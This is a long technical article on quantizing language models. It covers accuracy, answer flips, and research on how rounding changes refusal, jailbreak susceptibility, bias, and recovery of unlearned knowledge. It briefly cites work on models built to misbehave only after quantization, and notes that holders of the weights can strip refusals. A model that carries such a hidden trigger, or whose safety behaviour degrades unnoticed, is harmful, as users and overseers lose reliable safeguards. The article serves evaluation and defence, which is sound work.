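The original model and its quantized copy both score 70%, but 12 answers have flipped. Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.3125, perplexity is 2 for both models.

Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks, mostly with Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the 16-bit model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no flips.

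Gains and losses balance because models are less sure of their wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change. When Llama-2-70B answered an MMLU question correctly, its first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. At those rates, a model that scores 60% would lose 3 right answers per 100 questions and change about 5 wrong ones. Each question has only one right option, so a changed wrong answer may still be wrong, but even if only a third of those 5 became right, accuracy would fall by little more than a point.

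Dutta and colleagues see flips as a warning of damage that multiple-choice tests miss. They had GPT-4 grade the models' written answers to 80 two-part questions. All six methods lowered Llama-2-70B's score, from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23. However, two of them raised the 13-billion-weight model's score by about 0.3, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. With that much noise, a loss of 0.2 to 0.6 from a single method is weak evidence of damage, but the drop across all six suggests the damage may be real.

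A compressed copy can also differ from the original without being worse. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compressed Gemma-3-4B by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Two pruning methods caused the same KL divergence and nearly the same number of decision flips, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

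Almeida Felicio measures flips as the share of token positions where the most likely next token changes. In 802 altered copies of 19 models, this share was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence is harder to interpret because flips grow roughly with its square root. A small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. In Gemma 3, quantization-aware training cut KL divergence to 29–57% of its level after ordinary rounding, but cut flips only to 55–77%.

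A restart, a different batch size or different software can cause flips unrelated to rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips in excess of these.

A company that tests a 16-bit model and ships a 4-bit copy needs few flips (answers that change between the two), because otherwise its test results may not apply to the copy. A person choosing a model for a laptop has more reason to care about accuracy than about flips.

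### The best model for 4 GB

Leaving out scaling factors, 4 GB holds about 2 billion weights at 16 bits, 4 billion at 8, 8 billion at 4, or 16 billion at 2. The device reads the same 4 GB for each token in every case, so the upper limit on speed is the same. The choice therefore depends only on which model gives the best answers.

*The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports more than 35,000 experiments on the trade-off between the number of weights and the bits used for each, with models from 19 million to 176 billion weights at 3 to 16 bits. It compares models of equal total size by their average accuracy on four short tests of common sense and text completion. From 16 bits down to 4, models with more weights and fewer bits per weight scored higher. At 3 bits the pattern reversed, and the largest Pythia and OPT models scored little better than guessing. By this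 result, the best use of 4 GB is a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits.

The result depends on careful rounding. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that giving each group of 64 weights its own scale, instead of each group of 1,024, added only 0.24 bits per weight but helped almost as much as going from 4 bits to 5. Bohn and colleagues used a much cruder method, with a single set of permitted values for each whole matrix. The table shows the average scores of their Qwen3 models on three tests, where guessing would give about 33. The last column shows how much of its lead over guessing each model lost in going from 8 bits to 4.

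| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.2 | 41.3 | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.7 | 48.8 | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 58.6 | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 61.9 | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.5 | 66.6 | 17% |

With this rounding, the 4-billion-weight model at 8 bits beats the 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits and takes up no more memory. The table also shows that small models lose the most. Dutta and colleagues likewise found fewer flips in larger models, though 3 to 8% of Llama-2-70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits.

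Dettmers and Zettlemoyer only rounded finished models, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoQ*, trained each model further with the rounding in place, on about 10 billion tokens at 3 or 4 bits and 30 billion at 2 bits or fewer. A 2-bit model with 1 billion weights scored 1.8 points higher than a 4-bit model with 600 million, and used less memory. The 1-bit models fell behind, while ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit models did about equally well for their size and generally better than 4-bit ones. Of these three, Liu and colleagues favour 2 bits because chips can handle it most easily.

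The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they apply to different situations. An owner who can only round a finished model does best at about 4 bits with small groups, while a developer who can train the model for low precision may do better with 2 or 3 bits. But the evidence for 2 bits comes mostly from small models and short commonsense questions, and accuracy may drop more on harder tasks.

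### Training data and rounding loss

Two models of the same size can lose different amounts at the same precision. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a formula that predicts the loss. They trained 465 small models, most with 30 to 220 million weights and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of text, and rounded them to several precisions. For models trained at 16 bits and rounded with GPTQ, they found:

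added loss = C × (D^0.507 ÷ N^0.344) × e^(−P/0.591)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits after rounding, and C a constant. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so an added loss of 0.01 raises perplexity by about 1%.

According to the formula, training on ten times as much data multiplies the added loss by 3.2, and each bit removed multiplies it by 5.4. Doubling the number of weights reduces the added loss by 21%.

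Suppose a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, has an added loss of 0.02 at 4 bits. The formula then gives these values for other precisions and for the same model trained on ten times as much text:

| Bits | 1.6 trillion tokens | 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00002 | 0.00007 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

With 16 trillion training tokens, or 2,000 per weight, rounding to 4 bits raises perplexity by 7% and rounding to 3 bits by 42%. Llama-3-8B was trained on about as many tokens per weight. The starting value of 0.02 is an assumption, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants vary between set-ups, so the ratios matter more than the values.

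More training also improves the 16-bit model, but by less and less, while the added loss keeps growing. Beyond a certain amount of data, further training therefore makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues find this point by setting the two effects equal:

D = (β × B × N^0.344 × e^(P/0.591) ÷ (0.507 × C))^(1 ÷ (0.507 + β))

Here B × D^(−β) is the part of the 16-bit model's loss that more data can still remove, and the fitted β is about 0.5. Each extra bit multiplies the amount of data needed to reach the point by about 5.4, and at 8 bits that amount is unrealistically large. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight, Kumar and colleagues calculate that the problem becomes noticeable at about 5 bits and dominates below that.

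*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized copies, although the Pythia models it tested were trained on at most 300 billion tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both studies blamed the wrong cause. They rounded hundreds of versions of open models saved at different stages of training. The models had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For one of them, SmolLM3, the developers kept the learning rate, or step size, constant for about 10 trillion tokens. During that time, the loss from rounding rose quickly at first and then hardly changed. It rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training, which is a normal way to get the best 16-bit model.

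The researchers then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. The rounding loss grew with the amount of data when the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, as in the original study. When the learning rate stayed constant and fell only at the end, the rounding loss grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million. They suggest that a lower learning rate lets training settle where the loss rises more steeply on all sides, so the same rounding error increases the loss more.

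If they are right, developers can limit the damage. Higher learning rates reduced the loss from rounding, and so did averaging the weights of several saved versions of the model. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how well a model tolerates 4-bit training.

The amount of data may still matter, since the rounding loss did grow in the smaller of the two repeated models. Kumar and colleagues also saw their trend when they checked a different learning-rate schedule, though only on their smallest model. The number of training tokens alone is a poor guide to how much rounding will harm a model, so users have to test the particular model.

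### Eight bits

Rounding only the weights to 8 bits rarely does noticeable harm, even when each matrix has a single scale, as in Bohn and colleagues' method. Rounding the activations to 8 bits as well is less reliable. Dutta and colleagues report that one method that does this changed 3% of Llama-2-70B's right answers on MMLU but 36% of Yi-34B's.

### Four bits

With a good 4-bit method, scores on general tests usually fall by no more than a point or two, but reasoning scores fall further. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3 and Phi-4 models at 4 bits barely dropped on general tests but lost more on reasoning, especially on hard problems such as those from the AIME 2025 maths contest. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen3, most reasoning losses were below 4 points.

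A likely reason is that small errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that falls to 61%. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Rounded models also tend to write longer chains of reasoning, which offsets some of the speed gained from reading fewer bytes.

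Results for code are better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested four coding models with 7 to 32 billion weights as agents that write a program, run it and use the result to try again. Neither AWQ nor GPTQ caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits, although the largest model scored consistently lower when quantized. Quantization also changed how the agents worked. Before quantization, the 7-billion-weight model solved most of its problems at the first attempt, but its 4-bit copies relied much more on repeated attempts. A user would wait longer as a result, even if the final score stayed the same.

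Rounding seems to hurt models more on other agent tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises a study by Dong and colleagues, who compressed models and tested them on twelve agent tasks. Four-bit models performed 1 to 3% worse at using tools and planning workflows, but 10 to 15% worse in realistic applications. Coding agents may do better because they can try again when a test fails, whereas many everyday tasks have no such check.

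There is less evidence on long documents and on languages other than English. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, Dutta and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues relied mainly on short English questions. Rounding the KV cache can harm retrieval from long texts while barely affecting reasoning, but rounding the weights may have a different effect. Almeida Felicio included questions machine-translated into Portuguese and found that a given divergence changed about as many tokens as in English. This does not show how much accuracy a model loses in Portuguese or in languages that are rarer in its training data.

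### Three bits

At 3 bits, the result depends much more on the model and the task. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* found that the gap between reasoning and general tests widened for every model. Training after the main stage also matters. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that training SmolLM3 on long texts made it less sensitive to 3-bit rounding, but later training for reasoning made it much more sensitive.

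### Two bits and fewer

Simple rounding fails completely at 2 bits. In Almeida Felicio's tests, it changed the most likely next token at 94 to 100% of positions. Liu and colleagues compared quantization methods for Llama-3-8B on five commonsense tests, where guessing scores about 35 on average.

| Method | Bits per weight | Further training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | – | 74.6 |
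| Round-to-nearest | 2 | no | 35.7 |
| GPTQ | 2 | no | 35.9 |
| AQLM (codebooks) | 2.02 | no | 64.1 |
| EfficientQAT | 2.12 | yes | 65.5 |
| ParetoQ | 2 | yes | 71.2 |
| ParetoQ, ternary | 1.58 | yes | 69.0 |
| ParetoQ, 1-bit | 1 | yes | 64.1 |

GPTQ used only one scale per channel here, so smaller groups would probably have improved its results. Codebook methods avoid the collapse without further training but still lose 10 points. ParetoQ loses only 3.4 points at 2 bits.

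Zhang and colleagues cite methods for models below 2 bits that keep 61 to 69% of the 16-bit score without further training and up to 79% with further training. ParetoQ's 1-bit model kept 86% on the five tests above. These percentages understate the losses, because a model that only guessed would still get 47% of Llama-3-8B's score.

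## Whether a quantized copy keeps the original's safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and they usually test the result at 16 bits. The copy on a laptop is often a 4-bit file that somebody else made later, after checking little more than whether it still answers well. Anyone who trusts such a copy relies on three premises:

1. The developer tested the original and found it acceptably safe.
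2. The copy scores about as well as the original on measures of quality.
3. A copy that keeps the original's quality also keeps its safety behaviour.

If all three hold, the copy is about as safe as the original.

The first premise is only as reliable as the developer's test. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests in three languages. At 16 bits, 83% of its replies were safe in English, 32% in Arabic and 15% in Korean. The other replies included nonsense as well as harmful answers. A developer who tested this model only in English would know little about its behaviour in Korean at any precision.

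The second premise can be true on average even when many individual answers change, as the answer flips in the previous section showed. Researchers have tested the third premise most directly.

### Copies that kept their quality and stopped refusing

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. The six models each had at most about 7 billion weights. The formats were GGUF files at up to seven precisions, and 4-bit builds made with AWQ and GPTQ. The main quality measure, BERTScore, rates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text. The safety tests included AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions that a model should refuse.

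Kadadekar looked for copies whose quality had dropped by no more than 2 points while their refusal rate had fallen by at least 10. Nine copies met both conditions:

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
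| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Anyone who approved copies on this quality score alone would have passed all nine, so the third premise does not always hold. Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, although Kadadekar tested only 11 builds of those two types.

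The quality score is a weak point of the study. Rounding discards information, so the 8-point gain probably doesn't mean the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B became a better model. Its BERTScore may have risen because its answers changed in length or style, and a harder test, such as maths or programming, might have shown damage.

The GGUF files did much better at 4 bits and above. This table shows the largest change in refusal, up or down, according to an AI model that read the replies:

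| Format | Builds tested | Quality held, refusal fell | Largest change in judged refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

No Q4_K_M build changed judged refusal by more than 3 points, though Kadadekar rejected one of the six after combining all the safety checks.

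The two tables use different measures of refusal. The losses in the first seem to come from a search for typical refusal phrases, since the largest is 68 points and the judge's labels never show a change above 57. For one build of Mistral-7B, the two measures differed by 65 points. The choice of measure matters for borderline cases such as the Q3_K_S copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 13.6 points by one measure but at most 8.2 by the other, below Kadadekar's threshold. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model show very large losses by both measures. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 90% of them, and all nine copies stayed on the list.

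Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the builds of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone would usually produce mixed signs. If quality and safety were unrelated, the correlations in all six models would have the same sign only once in 32 times.

### How many labels change by chance

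A changed reply does not prove that 4-bit rounding weakened a model's safety training. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, first measured how much replies change when a model has barely changed, using 8-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights as controls.

The 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but most of their replies differed from the original's by at least one token. For 3 to 10% of prompts, an automated judge rated one model's reply harmful and the other's harmless. These differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A few prompts that the original refuses and a lower-bit copy answers are therefore very weak evidence that the lower precision changed the model's safety behaviour. Showing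 such a change requires a shift in the overall rate that doesn't also appear in the 8-bit copy.

Kaya then tested 4-bit copies in two settings. In the forced start, the researcher supplies the first eight tokens of a reply that has begun to comply, and the model continues from there, which measures how easily its refusal can be overcome. In the free start, the model receives jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around refusal, and begins the reply itself. The shifts below are in percentage points, and the statistically significant ones are in bold.

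| Model | Forced start: harmful replies, 8-bit copy | Forced start: harmful replies, 4-bit copy | Free start: jailbreaks answered, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

After quantization, Qwen2.5-3B was easier to push into harmful replies, and their rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy had written each reply, and found an increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. Most replies were cut off at 128 tokens, and the automated judge often missed harm in replies that had only just begun to comply. The evidence that harmful replies increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they increased.

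By contrast, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B answered fewer of the jailbreaks than the original did (34.8% against 45.0%), while the 8-bit copy stayed close to the original. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower rate does not mean it is better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless requests in advance.

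### Artificial errors of the same size

These shifts have two possible explanations. Refusal may be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding pushes a given model in the same direction. Or the direction may depend on which weights the rounding changed and whether it raised or lowered them. If only the size of the disturbance matters, a user can look for the copy with the smallest rounding error. If the pattern matters, two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, and the size of the error is a poor guide to how either behaves.

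To separate the two, Kaya built 16-bit models with artificial errors as large as those of the 4-bit copy. The four weights used earlier to explain rounding show how this works:

| Version | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.120 | −0.500 | 0.310 | 0.070 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.143 | −0.500 | 0.286 | 0.071 |
| Mirror image: each error reversed | 0.097 | −0.500 | 0.334 | 0.069 |
| Shuffled: same errors, other weights | 0.120 | −0.477 | 0.311 | 0.046 |

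Other versions replaced the errors with random noise of the same overall size. Kaya made three shuffled and three noisy versions of each model that had shifted, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

The size of the error alone does not seem to explain the direction of the shift. Some of the six random versions moved by several points, but their average shift, unlike the 4-bit copy's, was close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror images moved in the opposite direction to the real copies, by −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama, though neither shift was individually significant. When Kaya scaled the real error up or down, the shift grew or shrank roughly in proportion. Half the real error already caused a 5.8-point drop in the share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.2-3B answered, but it barely affected how well the model predicted text, so a perplexity check would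 probably have missed the change.

These results support the second explanation, that the specific rounding error determined the direction of the shift. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half as much as the real copy, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift would have occurred even with the error reversed.

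Other formats fit the same explanation. One 4-bit format that uses 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies 4.1 percentage points more often, but Q4_K_M, which also uses 5 bits per weight in these files, had no significant effect on either model. MXFP4 hurt text prediction more than any other usable format. It left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start result unchanged but reduced the share of jailbreaks that Llama-3.2-3B answered by 16 percentage points. A user could not have told from file size or perplexity which copies' safety behaviour had changed.

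### Why the two studies differ

Kadadekar and Kaya both found that Q4_K_M changes refusal very little. Their results differ for AWQ and GPTQ, even on the same model. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 21 to 23 points in these formats. In Kaya's free-start test, an AWQ copy of that model showed no clear shift, and a GPTQ copy answered jailbreaks 5.2 points less often than the original.

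Kaya's controls suggest a way to reconcile the two results. AWQ and GPTQ depend on their calibration text, so two people who apply the same method to the same model can produce different errors. If the specific errors determine which way safety behaviour shifts, their copies can shift in opposite directions. The prompts also differed: Kadadekar counted refusals of plainly harmful instructions, while Kaya used jailbreaks. It remains unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the copies and how much from the tests until someone runs both sets of copies on the same prompts.

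Some quantized copies are broken. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B because it could barely predict text. Al Hakim and colleagues made a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B whose accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. Faulty conversions might also explain some of the largest drops in refusals, particularly if the quality score is too lenient to detect them.

Researchers have looked for a measurement inside the model that could replace behavioural tests. Earlier work found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of their values. In Kadadekar's tests, this direction stayed almost the same in every quantized copy, including those that had stopped refusing. In Kaya's tests, the 4-bit quantization error moved both models along the direction as expected, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Prosvirnin,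 Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, point out that a model can internally represent a request as dangerous and still answer it, so an internal check and a check of the replies may give different results.

The wording of refusals is a more promising sign and takes less work to measure. Copies that refuse less also tend to lose the stock phrases that opened the original's refusals. Kadadekar combined four measures of this into a score that flagged all nine copies in the first table, plus one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low-risk. But the score was tuned on those same copies, and Kadadekar says it needs recalibrating before it is used elsewhere.

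### Deception, bias and other languages

Refusing harmful requests is only one kind of safety behaviour. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested several others in Qwen3-4B, using 300 prompts per test and an AI judge.

| Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | Plain 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows clear instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handles ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
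| Goes along with deception | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Fulfils harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

The plain 4-bit copy went along with deceptive requests 11 points more often than the original, although it followed clear instructions almost as well. Relying on the clear-instruction test alone would again have been misleading, though the test with ordinary requests did show a loss. The rise in harmful replies from 14.7% to 19.0% could be due to chance with 300 prompts, and the AWQ copy gave fewer harmful replies than the original.

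The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to do much worse. Its plain 4-bit copy fulfilled 77.6% of harmful requests, compared with 56.7% at 16 bits. However, 42% of the copy's replies were incoherent, up from 3%. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. In one example, a user asks for an insult and the model repeats sentences about "insinuating". Such a reply neither refuses the request nor gives harmful help, so the judge's figure of 77.6% may greatly overstate the danger. The copy also solved only 9% of programming problems, down from 41%, so anyone who tested it would have noticed how much its quality had fallen.

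Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, studied social bias in three models with about 4 to 7 billion weights. Each model answered 12,148 questions five times at each precision. The text accompanying each question never gave enough information to answer it, so the right answer was always to say so. For example, a text might mention an old man and a young man applying for a job, and the question might ask which one is bad with computers.

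Rath and Maliakkal took the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer and counted how many each quantized copy answered that way at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83% |

This count can only go up because it leaves out questions on which the original was already biased, some of which improved. But the share of stereotyped answers to all questions also rose, from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits. The reported averages imply that when the model became biased on a question at 3 bits, it gave the stereotyped answer in about nine out of ten attempts.

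Rath and Maliakkal argue that standard quality measures miss the damage quantization does to safety behaviour. This is hard to defend at 3 bits, where perplexity, one of those measures, rose by 10 to 83%. Their argument is stronger at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by 3 to 4% in two of the models and by 10.5% in Phi-3.5-mini.

Most of these tests used English. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ, the share of safe replies to harmful requests stayed at 87% in English but fell from 81% to 74% in Korean and from 81% to 72% in Arabic. With AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share fell by 3 points in English, 6 in Korean and 7 in Arabic. Safety training may be weaker in languages other than English, so the same rounding error could damage it more.

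The models in these audits have at most about 8 billion weights. Larger models change fewer of their answers when rounded, so their refusal rates may also change less, but these studies did not test that. AI judges produced nearly all the labels. The exception is Kaya's forced-start test, where Kaya was the only person labelling replies.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as private data, copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons. This is called unlearning. They train the model further to make it worse at the unwanted material while keeping it good at everything else.

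Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding can undo unlearning. They tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. At 16 bits, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after 4-bit rounding they retained 83%. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to simple rounding, and 8-bit rounding changed little.

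Quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose it raises a weight from 0.120 to 0.121. With the 4-bit scale of 0.0714 from the earlier example, both values get the code 2, so quantized copies of the original and unlearned models store the same number. With 8 bits, the scale is about 0.00394, so 0.120 gets the code 30 and 0.121 gets 31, which preserves the change.

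*QUAIL* (2026) says that a change to a weight vanishes in quantization if it is smaller than half a rounding step. This is strictly true only of a weight in the middle of its rounding interval, since a smaller change can push a weight near the edge into the next interval. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured the changes that real methods make to individual weights and found them 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest step of a common 4-bit format.

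Results on news articles show how completely rounding can restore the original model's behaviour. The models below are all quantized to 4 bits and scored on how closely their answers match the correct ones. The last model was not trained on the articles to be removed.

| Model at 4 bits | Removed articles | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | 50.9 | 45.8 |
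| After unlearning with SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| After unlearning with Wang and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Trained without the removed articles | 36.0 | 46.5 |

At 16 bits, the unlearned model scored only 27.1 on the removed articles and 23.1 on the others. Rounding restored both the useful and the unwanted knowledge, leaving the model almost the same as a rounded copy of the original.

SURE, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, makes larger changes but only in the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only a few layers. Both methods lower the score on the removed articles to about the level of a model that never saw them, but they also leave the score on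 the other articles 8 to 14 points below that model's. *QUAIL* trains for output differences large enough to survive rounding, and reports that much less of the removed knowledge returns at 4 bits.

The measured recovery is smaller for dangerous knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, and 4-bit rounding raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by no more than 7 points. Their own method changes only the layers most responsible for the knowledge and enlarges every change to at least a full rounding step. Rounding then lowered that accuracy by a further 4 points, while general knowledge stayed within 3 points of the original.

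The same mechanism could erase refusal training, which also adjusts an existing model. But then rounding should make every model refuse less, and Llama-3.2-3B refused more. Vanishing updates therefore explain the failure of unlearning much better than they explain the mixed results for refusal.

### Repairing the copy

The simplest remedy is to round the weights less coarsely. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a statistically significant shift in safety behaviour after correction for the number of tests, but an 8-bit copy needs almost twice the memory of a 4-bit one.

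Researchers have proposed repairs at each stage of making the copy:

- **Before rounding.** Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short stage after safety training. They make small random changes to the weights, find the layers where such changes weaken safety most, and train those layers to tolerate them.
- **During rounding.** *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) makes safety part of the goal that the rounding method pursues, alongside matching the original's outputs. *Q-realign* (2026) keeps activations for harmless requests close to their original values and pushes those for harmful requests away from them.
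- **After rounding.** *Q-resafe* (2025) patches a finished copy. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, the patch needs extra curated data and leaves some weights at higher precision, which gives up part of the benefit of quantization.

Al Hakim and colleagues also keep some weights at higher precision. They estimate how much each weight affects safety and fairness compared with general ability, keep the highest-ranked weights at 16 bits, and round the rest with AWQ. In their main tests, the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B was:

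| Llama-3.1-8B | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83% | 15% | 32% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 81% | 10% | 25% |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90% | 66% | 89% |

In these tests, 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits, so the model averaged about 11 bits per weight. That is more than an ordinary 8-bit copy uses, so the method saves little memory. The repaired copy also gave more than four times as many safe replies in Korean as the original, which is hard to explain by unchanged weights preserving the original's behaviour. The copy may have become more likely to refuse requests in general, which a test with harmless Korean requests could reveal.

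With only 20% of its weights kept at 16 bits, an average of about 7 bits per weight, the quantized model gave a smaller share of harmful replies than the original on two English tests. But ordinary AWQ had not made the model less safe on those tests, so they are a poor way to judge whether protecting weights restores safety. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried *Q-resafe*'s method for choosing which weights to protect, which did better on one of these tests and worse on the other.

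### Accident and tampering

The changes described so far are accidental. Whoever makes the copy wants a smaller file, and rounding error makes the model refuse less, refuse more or recover what it had unlearned. Someone can also plan the change in advance. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

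A user can check whether quantization has accidentally changed a model's safety behaviour by comparing the copy with its original on the same prompts, using an 8-bit copy as a control. This comparison is less useful for detecting tampering, because the tester may not know which behaviour to look for, so it also matters who published the weights. A person who wants a model that never refuses is not much affected by either problem, since anyone who holds the weights can deliberately remove refusals at any precision.

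## How capable a model people can run at home, and who can afford the memory

Whether local models refuse harmful requests matters more if those models are capable and many people can run them. A person can use a given model at home if four conditions hold:

1. The developer has published the weights.
2. The person's device has enough memory to hold them.
3. The device generates text fast enough for the task.
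4. The person can afford the device.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fails the first condition because its weights can't be downloaded, so people can't run it at home on any hardware. Anyone can download GLM-4.7, but its 358 billion weights take up 201 GB at 4.5 bits each, and of the devices compared earlier, only the 512 GB Mac Studio can hold them. NVIDIA's DGX Spark can hold a dense model with 170 billion weights but generates fewer than 3 tokens per second with it. The 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 meets the first three conditions on an RTX 5090, so the remaining condition is whether the user can afford the card.

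The speed a user needs depends on the task. Six tokens per second is about reading speed and is enough for a short answer. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, noted in 2025 that some reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer. An answer of that length takes 56 minutes at 6 tokens per second, and just over 3 minutes at the roughly 100 tokens per second that an RTX 5090 can reach with Gemma 4.

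### The lag on a gaming card

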